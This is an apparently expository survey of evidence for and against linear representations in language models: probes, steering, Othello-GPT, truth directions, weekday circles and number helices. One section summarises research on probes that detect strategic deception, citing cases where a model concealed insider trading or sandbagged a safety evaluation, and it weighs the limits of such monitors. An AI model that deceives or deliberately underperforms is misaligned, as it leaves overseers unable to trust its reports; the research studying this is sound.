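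Suppose a researcher erases all linear information about formality at one token position in one layer, and the model's wording still matches the formality of the text. The information could be coming from another position, or a nonlinear form of it could have survived the erasure. To test this, the researcher can take two texts that differ only in formality and swap the entire remaining activation at that position between them. If the wording doesn't change, the model probably gets the information elsewhere. If the wording does change, and repeated checks find no linear trace of formality, the model is probably using a nonlinear representation.

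## Reasons to expect linear representations

Probes and interventions test one feature at a time. If training pushed networks towards linear representations, researchers would have a reason to expect them for untested features too. The best-developed argument that training does this starts at the last layer, where token scores are a linear function of the activation.

### Equal odds and parallel differences

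In Park and colleagues' last-layer algebra, the log odds between two tokens are a·v, where v is the difference between their unembedding vectors. Let v₁ be the difference for "children" and "kids", and v₂ the difference for "purchase" and "buy". Suppose that in any context the model gives "children" the same odds over "kids" as it gives "purchase" over "buy". Then every activation satisfies

a·v₁ = a·v₂, and so a·(v₁ − v₂) = 0.

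So v₁ − v₂ is orthogonal to every activation the model produces. If those activations span the whole space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so v₁ and v₂ are identical. In the invented two-number model, where v₁ is (1, −1), two contexts are enough to determine v₁. Activations of (3, 1) and (1, 2) give readings of 2 and −1, and only (1, −1) produces both.

Researchers had used similar arguments to explain analogies between word vectors. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a version for next-token prediction. In their simplified picture of language, each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so "king" or "queen" could follow. Suppose the log odds for an open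 concept don't depend on the context or on the other concepts. Then the vector differences between tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", are all parallel, at least within the space spanned by the vectors for these contexts.

The condition holds when concepts are independent, but concepts in real text often aren't. "The nurse said that" and "The plumber said that" both leave gender open, yet a model may give "she" different odds after each. Even the weaker condition in the formality example, that different pairs agree within each context, can easily fail. A chess commentary can make "queen" much more likely than "king" without making "woman" more likely than "man". Jiang and colleagues call their own condition stringent and give another argument that doesn't rely on it.

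### The pull of gradient descent

That argument applies when the context determines the concept, which in this example is formality. In a court judgment, "kids" should get almost no probability compared with "children", and in a text message the reverse. Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, never gives a probability of exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little more by pushing the two scores further apart.

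Let formal contexts have the activation (2, 1) and casual ones (−2, 1), and let (p, q) be the difference between the formal and casual words of some pair. A simplified version of the training loss is

e^(−(2p + q)) + e^(−(2p − q)).

Gradient descent on this loss increases p without limit and shrinks q towards zero, whatever their starting values. The differences for "children" and "kids" and for "purchase" and "buy" therefore both end up pointing along (1, 0), even without assuming that their odds match.

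Jiang and colleagues proved the general result for fixed context activations. They also considered activations that are trained at the same time. If the vectors start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other, the difference between formal and casual activations lines up with the difference between formal and casual words. One vector could then work for both reading and steering, which generally need different vectors.

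The proof leaves out everything the model has to learn except one concept. It also gives each context its own freely adjustable vector, whereas a transformer has to compute that vector through its layers. The researchers then trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them. Token differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In Llama 2, they compared activations for the same sentences in French and Spanish. The average difference aligned better with related word pairs than with unrelated ones, but the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations. The tendency towards parallel differences therefore seems to be real, though much weaker in a real model.

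### Why the proof stops at the last layer

Both arguments depend on the log odds being a dot product with the activation, so they share the last-layer limit of Park and colleagues' theory. For an activation a from an earlier layer, the log odds are

F(a)·(u₁ − u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two unembedding vectors and F stands for all the computation in the remaining layers. Equal odds for two pairs of words now put a constraint on F(a), but they hardly restrict a. A middle layer could store formality along a curve, provided that later layers straightened it out.

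The residual stream connects earlier layers to the output, since each activation is one term in the final sum. But the terms that later layers add also depend nonlinearly on that activation.

### What good predictors have in common

Two models can make identical predictions with different activations, for example if one is a rotated copy of the other. Linear structure in one model might therefore be an accident of its particular activations. Identifiability results address this by identifying properties that all models with the same predictions must share.

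Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts generate both a text and its next token, and that the model has learned to predict that token perfectly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the last-layer activation is approximately

a ≈ A·q + b,

where A is a fixed matrix, b is a constant vector, and q lists the log probability of every combination of concepts, given the text so far.

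Suppose a text is 72% likely to be formal French, 18% casual French, 8% formal English and 2% casual English. Subtracting the log probability of casual French from that of formal French gives log 4, and so does the same subtraction for English. Log 4 is the log odds that the text is formal. Because subtraction is linear, a linear probe can recover these log odds from the activation if A preserves them.

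The theorem doesn't guarantee that A preserves it. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and A has to compress that list into a few thousand numbers. The conditions are also strict. The formula is exact if the text and the next token together completely determine the concepts. If they only nearly determine them, one further condition is that the probabilities of the concepts barely change from one token to another, for a set of tokens whose vectors span the activation space. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because each token depends on only a few concepts. But researchers find concept directions using pairs like "children" and "kids". If "children" makes formality 90% likely and "kids" makes it 10% likely, the pair is far from meeting the condition.

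According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), Marconato and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under suitable conditions, linear structure for a relation appears either in every model with the same next-token probabilities or in none. This would make linearity a consequence of what a model has learned to predict rather than an accident. The result doesn't tell us which relations are linear, and real models never match each other's probabilities exactly. The same paper cites Valer and colleagues (2026), who found that the linearity of relations varied with the model, the layer and even the wording of the relation.

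### How many features fit

Superposition lets a model linearly represent the concepts it needs, even if they far outnumber its dimensions, as long as the interference between them stays small. In 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size, so a feature active at strength 1 shifts the reading of another feature by about that much. Some shifts are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and forty active features together add noise of about √40/64, or 0.1. This is small enough that readings still distinguish a feature that is on (near 1) from one that is off (near 0).

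If all forty shifts happened to have the same sign, though, the error would be about 0.63. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives bounds that hold even in the worst case. The bounds differ for linear representation and linear accessibility. They assume that there are m features, of which at most k are active at once, and give the number of dimensions, d, needed to recover the value of every feature to within an error ε:

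- If features are represented linearly but the decoder can use any method, a multiple of k·log(m/k) dimensions is enough. This is an older result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements.
- If the decoder must be linear too, a multiple of k²·log m is enough, and no arrangement can manage with less than a multiple of (k²/log k)·log(m/k).

The k² comes from the worst case. Keeping each dot product below ε/k guarantees that the total error from k features stays below ε. A typical dot product is 1/√d, so d must be at least about k²/ε². The logarithm accounts for unusually large dot products among so many pairs. With forty active features and an error of 0.1, k²/ε² is 160,000, but about 4,000 dimensions are enough to keep the typical noise at that level.

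The lower bound shows that choosing directions more cleverly than at random can't do much to avoid the k². The responses of the m probes to the m features form an m × m table. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. But the table is the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix, so if d is too small, the off-diagonal entries can't all be small. At least one probe then responds with the same sign to k other features, and an input containing those k features gives it a wrong reading. Adding a threshold and a simple nonlinear function to the probe, which makes it resemble a neuron, doesn't help much either.

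The number of features can still be very large, because for a fixed k, doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit. So a shortage of dimensions is not a good objection to linear representation as long as few features are active at once. But the theorems show only that a linear code is possible. When many features are active together, a nonlinear decoder needs far fewer dimensions than a linear one, which is a reason to expect some nonlinear decoding. However, the standard nonlinear decoder solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, and it is unclear whether a transformer's layers could do anything comparable.

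### Facts that appear often in training

None of these arguments explains why a model would represent some things linearly and others not. The most direct evidence on this comes from facts. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They took the activation s at the end of the name "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and the last-layer activation o from which the model predicts "trumpet". They then tested whether a single matrix and constant could replace the computation between them for every musician:

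o ≈ W·s + b.

They estimated this map without training it. For each of eight examples, they measured how o responds to small changes in s. They then averaged the resulting matrices and scaled up the average because it underestimated how much o changes.

For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the language model GPT-J for most subjects. GPT-J could name 69 companies' chief executives correctly, but no linear method tested on this relation matched the model more than 6% of the time, so the model didn't retrieve these facts through one linear map.

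Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, connected this variation to the training data. They used GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data is public, and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together. To score a relation, they recorded how often they could change the model's answer by using the relation's linear map to edit the subject's activation, for instance to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. This success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone.

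The average success rate passed 90% at the following thresholds:

| Model | Average co-occurrences of subject and object |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

Merullo and colleagues also tested versions of the OLMo models saved during training. Relations that had already passed the threshold tended to have good linear maps after just 41 billion of the roughly 2 trillion training tokens. The thresholds aren't strict, since some rarer relations were also linear. The comparison covered only three models, so the apparent advantage of larger ones could be due to something other than size.

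The facts about stars and their constellations are an exception. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B still got 84% of these facts right when given a few examples, but edits with the linear map worked only 44% of the time. Accuracy therefore doesn't require a good linear map. The researchers counted frequencies but didn't vary them, so they can't tell whether repetition causes linearity or something else about frequent relations does.

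Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker connection in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. Across 28 relations, co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.46 with how often the linear map matched the model's answer. The earlier 0.82 was for the success of edits, a different measure of linearity, so the two figures don't contradict each other. A score that ignored the relation correlated more strongly, at 0.74. To compute it, they gave the model only a prompt such as "France is known for", used a linear approximation to see which words the activation for "France" made likely, and checked how highly the model's answer to the real question ranked among them. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

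Their explanation is that a relation looks linear when the subject's activation already makes the answer prominent. France readily evokes Paris, but most people's names don't evoke their fathers. The linear map matched the model 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. Frequent co-occurrence might work by making an answer prominent, though nobody has shown that it does.

Another of their experiments suggests that the matrix W isn't specific to the relation. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant b for capitals with the W·s term for largest cities. This gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the capital relation's own map, while the constant alone gave none. The matrix seems to extract what the model associates with a country, and the constant seems to select the kind of answer. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear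 Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a different test, applying each relation's map to the subjects of all the others. The maps extracted broad properties that recur across relations instead of encoding each relation separately.

High scores can also arise because these studies compare only the first token of each answer. In the relation between people and their universities, OLMo 3's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without distinguishing one university from another.

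### Linear in the middle

The theory applies to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that the clearest linear structure in experiments is usually around the middle of the network. In the Othello model, the near-perfect probes for "mine" and "yours" read the fourth of seven layers. In a 28-layer language model, probing and steering for properties such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The nonlinear representations in their survey come most often from the last layer.

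Hernandez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-J. For the relation between athletes and their sports, the linear map worked well from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. They suggest that a token's activation first comes to contain information about the current word and later loses much of it to make room for predicting the next one. In the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the token after "Messi" is "plays", so the activation at "Messi" no longer needs to contain "soccer" in the last layers. When they changed the prompt so that the sport came right after the name, the map kept improving in later layers.

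This could explain part of the mismatch. The softmax argument covers only concepts that distinguish one possible next token from another, while researchers often probe for properties such as the truth of a statement, which may have little effect on the next token. Finding those properties poorly represented at the last layer wouldn't contradict the theory. One could test this by measuring how well a linear probe decodes formality at each layer, both where the next word is "kids" or "children" and where it is a comma. Formality should remain linearly decodable up to the last layer in the first case and may become less so in the second.

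That would still not explain the linear structure in the middle layers. The usual suggestion is that networks tend to encode information as directions because the next layer can extract it with little computation. Lee and colleagues consider this largely speculative and list the relationship between depth and linearity as an open problem.

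## Concepts found as linear directions

Theory gives some reason to expect linear representations, but most of the evidence for them comes from individual cases. The best-documented cases are in open-weight language models, whose activations anyone can record, and in a small network trained on a board game. Some of the directions found in these models, such as the refusal direction, control the model's output, while others have only been shown to be readable by a probe.

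### A board the model never sees

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named a square, and the model received no board, rules or colours. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorised games can't explain this, because another model, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

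Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

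This looked like a feature that the model used and stored nonlinearly, which would have been a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a single neuron that suggested otherwise. On one player's turns, it fired when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on the other player's turns, it fired when the colours were reversed, so it was responding to whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was.

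In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the squares of the Othello board as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while probes for black and white never got above 75%. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), reports 99.5% with the new labels.

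The directions also worked for steering. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from the more complicated nonlinear method. Othello therefore provides evidence that the board state can be decoded from the model's activations and that the model uses these directions to predict moves.

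### The right question or a convenient one

This result may mean that the earlier probes were trained to detect the wrong feature. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that predicts both players' moves needs to track whose disc is on a square and has little use for its colour. Nanda reports that Chris Olah had predicted something like this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello studies. Olah expected the nonlinear probe to be doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. The hypothesis had therefore led to a prediction that could have been wrong.

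A less favorable interpretation is that researchers can redefine a feature until its representation is linear. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using gravity as an example, since it depends on the squared distance between two objects. A neuron that encodes squared distance represents it linearly but represents distance nonlinearly. If researchers may always choose the description that makes a representation linear, no failed probe can count as evidence against the hypothesis.

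In Othello, the evidence favours the first reading. The new labels come from one simple rule, which swaps the colours on every other turn for all 64 squares at once, so they could hardly be tailored to the activations. The same directions can also be used to steer the model, and some attention heads attend only to "my" moves or only to "your" moves. This evidence supports only this redefinition, so anyone who redefines another feature after a probe fails needs similar evidence beyond the improved fit.

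A later test shows that the black-and-white probes had found little. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that included who had placed each disc and how long ago, but not which discs had flipped. These classifiers got 80% of squares right for black, white and empty, while a linear probe on the activations got 74%. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the classifiers got 81% and the linear probe got 99%, so only this probe had clearly recovered the effect of flipping.

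The board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than their probes needed to recover the whole board. It may use a shortcut based on which squares are empty, since an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. Steering still worked late in the game, so the model probably uses more than one method.

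The training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a study by Vafa and colleagues of a version trained on championship games. It sometimes predicted a move after one sequence but not after another that led to the same board. Yet nonlinear probes on the championship version got about 90% of squares right in the original study, so a board can be decodable even when the model's predictions for it are inconsistent. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones in the version trained on random games, but they leave causal tests to future work.

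### Maps and dates

Most early evidence for linear representation concerned features with two or a few values. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for continuous features in the Llama 2 models. They ran tens of thousands of names through the models, including names of cities, lakes, historical figures and songs, and recorded the activation at each name's last token. They then fitted linear regressions to predict latitude and longitude or a date from these activations.

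The table gives R² for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The last column comes from Garg, who tried to predict the same values from the spelling of the names alone.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.61 |
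| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.46 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.33 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.60 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.16 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

The nonlinear probes, which had 256 hidden units, did hardly any better than the linear ones. But the spelling of a place's name reveals a surprising amount about its location, partly because some names contain the answer, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". The linear probes still explain most of what spelling leaves unexplained for the world and the US, but not for New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities, because the largest model did best on New York City. However, that model's score there is within the margin of error of the spelling score.

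A probe could also score highly without any map in the model. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country and nothing else about location. A probe could set its weights for each direction to that country's latitude and longitude. It would then place each city near the middle of its country, but the geography would have come entirely from the probe's training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each place by the share of all places in the dataset that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Lower is better, and guessing would give 0.5. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.071 normally and 0.164 for countries the probe had never seen. When they left out New York boroughs instead, the score rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing. The probe tended to put an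 unseen country in the right direction but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, since the result could also come from directions for regions that cross national borders.

The probes show that place and time can be decoded from the model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that track place or time, and their basic interventions on these neurons give some evidence that the model uses them, but not that it uses the probes' directions. Dates can also be read out linearly without lying on a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted a curve to activations for release dates in the smallest Llama 2 model.

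### True and false statements

*The Geometry of Truth* tests whether Llama 2 has one direction for truth that works across topics. Its datasets contain simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan". If a probe has learned to detect truth, rather than something about cities or wording, it should also work on datasets it wasn't trained on.

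The table lists published accuracies for difference-of-means probes on two Llama 2 models and Garg's results for classifiers given only the wording. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
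| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes found something more general than topic or vocabulary. The probes also can't simply have tracked how likely the text was, because true statements in the negated translations tended to be less probable than false ones, with a correlation of −0.89 in the 70B model.

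The other rows show how easily a probe trained on narrower data can learn the wrong thing. The probe that scored 7% did far worse than guessing, so it had found a strong signal that pointed the wrong way. It may have learned to detect whether the first number was bigger, which makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false.

Marks and Tegmark explain such failures by supposing that activations contain both truth and another feature that tracks truth in only some datasets. For cities, the second feature might be how closely the two names are associated. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 2 for closely associated names and −2 for others:

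| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) |

The difference of means for the two plain statements is (2, 4). On "Paris is not in Japan" this probe gives 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6, so it classifies a true statement as false. It also misclassifies the other negated statement. With all four statements in the training data, the associations cancel and the difference of means becomes (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly. If the second feature were weaker, with values of 0.5 and −0.5, a probe trained only on plain statements would also work on negated ones.

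Whether a truth probe transfers depends on how strong the competing features are, as well as on whether a truth direction exists. *The Geometry of Truth* concludes that larger models represent truth more abstractly, but the 70B model's 37% on negated cities, against 75% for the smaller model, doesn't fit that pattern neatly.

Truth is linearly decodable for simple factual statements, and causal evidence shows that models also use this information. When Marks and Tegmark replaced the activations near the end of "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with those from the same sentence about Toronto, the model became more likely to label the statement true. Moving activations along the probes' directions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Difference-of-means directions had the largest effect.

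In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models may represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Information about whether the last claim was true therefore helps a model predict the next one. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false linearly, which improved its predictions.

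### Deception

A false statement isn't necessarily deceptive, because the speaker may be mistaken. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried to detect deception itself in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one probe on responses to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

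Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every deceptive response.

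The scores also depend on knowing which responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that lies because its prompt asks it to play a liar may not be trying to mislead anyone. A probe trained on such examples could detect role-play, or the wording associated with it, and miss deception that the prompt didn't ask for.

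Role-played data has caused a similar problem for probes that predict users' characteristics. Garg, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported accuracies of 94% to 98% for probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama 2's activations. But their conversations came from models playing users with those characteristics, and a classifier given only the text scored 92% to 98%. The model may well represent these characteristics, but these scores don't establish that it does. The evidence on deception likewise concerns whether it can be decoded from activations, and nobody is sure the labels are correct.

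### Reasoning and recall

Researchers often want to reuse a direction found in one version of a model in the next version. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether a direction persists through further training. Earlier work had reported that a single direction separates questions that need reasoning from those that need memory, and a training method called DiRL keeps such a direction fixed while the model changes. Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length.

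Before further training, the difference of means at the best layer separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.00. A logistic regression that used all 1,024 numbers in the activation did no better, so the difference of means was as good a direction as the one logistic regression found. Nabi takes this as evidence that the distinction is effectively one-dimensional, but the comparison can't show that, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no label always uses a single direction, however many numbers it takes as input.

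It is also doubtful that the direction represents reasoning. A classifier that used only word frequencies was 96% accurate, because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. Nabi accepts this limitation and claims only to have separated these two groups of tasks, not to have found a general reasoning direction.

For the second part of the test, Nabi used a public version of the model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A newly fitted direction still separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but its cosine similarity with the old direction averaged only 0.45 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

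The old direction may still be useful. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so these two were clearly related. At a cosine of 0.45, the old direction would pick up 45% of the distance between the two groups' averages, which might be enough to tell them apart. Nabi's scores for the trained model come from refitted directions, so they don't measure how well the old one works. The study included no interventions, so it shows that the concept can be decoded from both versions of the model, but not that either version uses the direction.

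## Features that no single direction captures

A single direction works well for a concept that is either present or absent, or that varies in degree. Days of the week fit neither pattern because they repeat in a cycle. Since 2024, researchers have found several concepts whose representations seem to need more than one direction. They have also found a type of small network that uses the same directions for several things at once. Most of these cases contradict the linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis limits each feature to one direction.

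### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model arranges the days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0. Day k then sits at an angle of 2πk/7, so its coordinates are

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

and neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Adding three days means rotating by 3 × 360/7, or about 154 degrees. This takes Monday from (1, 0) to Thursday's position at (−0.90, 0.43), and the same rotation takes Friday past the weekend to Monday.

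A single direction can't replace the circle. Along the Monday direction, Monday has a value of 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Rotating the direction separates these pairs, but even the best rotation leaves some days only 0.19 apart, while neighbours on the circle are 0.87 apart. That rotation also puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. In noisy activations, one value can't reliably distinguish all seven days. Separate yes-or-no probes for each day wouldn't reveal this problem, because each day has a direction along which only its value is above 0.8.

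Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open-weight language models. They needed a way to distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features plotted together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that meet at least one of two conditions:

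- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

The ideal weekday circle can't be split into independent parts or into a mixture of separate parts. Its two coordinates depend on each other, since the sine must be 0 if the cosine is 1, and choosing different axes doesn't remove the dependence. If the circle were a mixture, most days would have the same value along some direction and so lie on one straight line, but a line can pass through at most two of the seven points. Real activations never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to meeting each one.

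"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders to look for features that need more than one direction. The researchers grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for how hard a group is to split into simpler features. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and they couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed others.

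To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers fitted a linear map from activations at the day's token to the circle, then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so having the circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

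### A ring or seven spokes

Chris Olah had suggested that continuity would be evidence for a multidimensional feature, and Engels and colleagues found some continuity in Mistral. The model's representation of "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday, and that of "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that distances along the curves such features form match distances between the model's output distributions.

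Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between the days on the circle mean anything, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They first moved activations around the circle at a constant speed. In layer 2, this hardly changed the model's behaviour near each day but changed it quickly between days. In layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. They argue that steering looked smooth in the earlier work because the intervention came so late, when few layers remain to amplify or suppress the differences.

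They also tested whether anything filled the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Clock times moved the weekday activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the hour almost entirely outside the weekday plane. After a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

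Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. As the sentences became less certain, activations moved towards the centre of the circle but mostly stayed on the line for one of the two days. Olah's version of the hypothesis predicts this pattern for a ray, where distance from the origin measures strength.

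So the weekday circle may be seven rays in a plane rather than one continuous feature. It could still pass the test for irreducibility, which doesn't require continuity. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently. They also say that low sensitivity to small changes, which they measured near each day, may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces.

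### Adding numbers on a helix

Numbers have both an order and repeating patterns, such as their last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent both. They began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and found that one direction rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, revealed repeating components as well. They combined these in a formula for the activation of a number a:

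activation ≈ C·[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

where C is a matrix and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. This generalized helix has one line and four repeating components.

A model can add 27 and 15 by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 27 sits at 252 degrees and 15 at 180. The sum is 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72 degrees, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 54 degrees. They add to 151.2 degrees, the position of 42. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, and the circles with shorter periods help to tell them apart.

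Rotating by a fixed angle is a linear operation, but here the angle depends on the second number. The formula for adding angles,

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y,

multiplies readings from the two numbers, which no linear map can do. A model could therefore store both numbers in a form that linear maps can read and still need its nonlinear layers to add them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula by replacing the activation for the first number with the formula's prediction. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms, and 6.13 for the same number of principal components. But the principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the model's representation of numbers seems to have structure that the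 formula leaves out.

A similar mechanism handles calendar problems, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model added 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converted 14 to February, although it represents the 12 months as a circle and could have rotated August by half a turn. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from a month problem into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually gave the month problem's sum, sometimes plus 100. Month problems with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is March and the two sums would be at the same point on a circle of 12 months.

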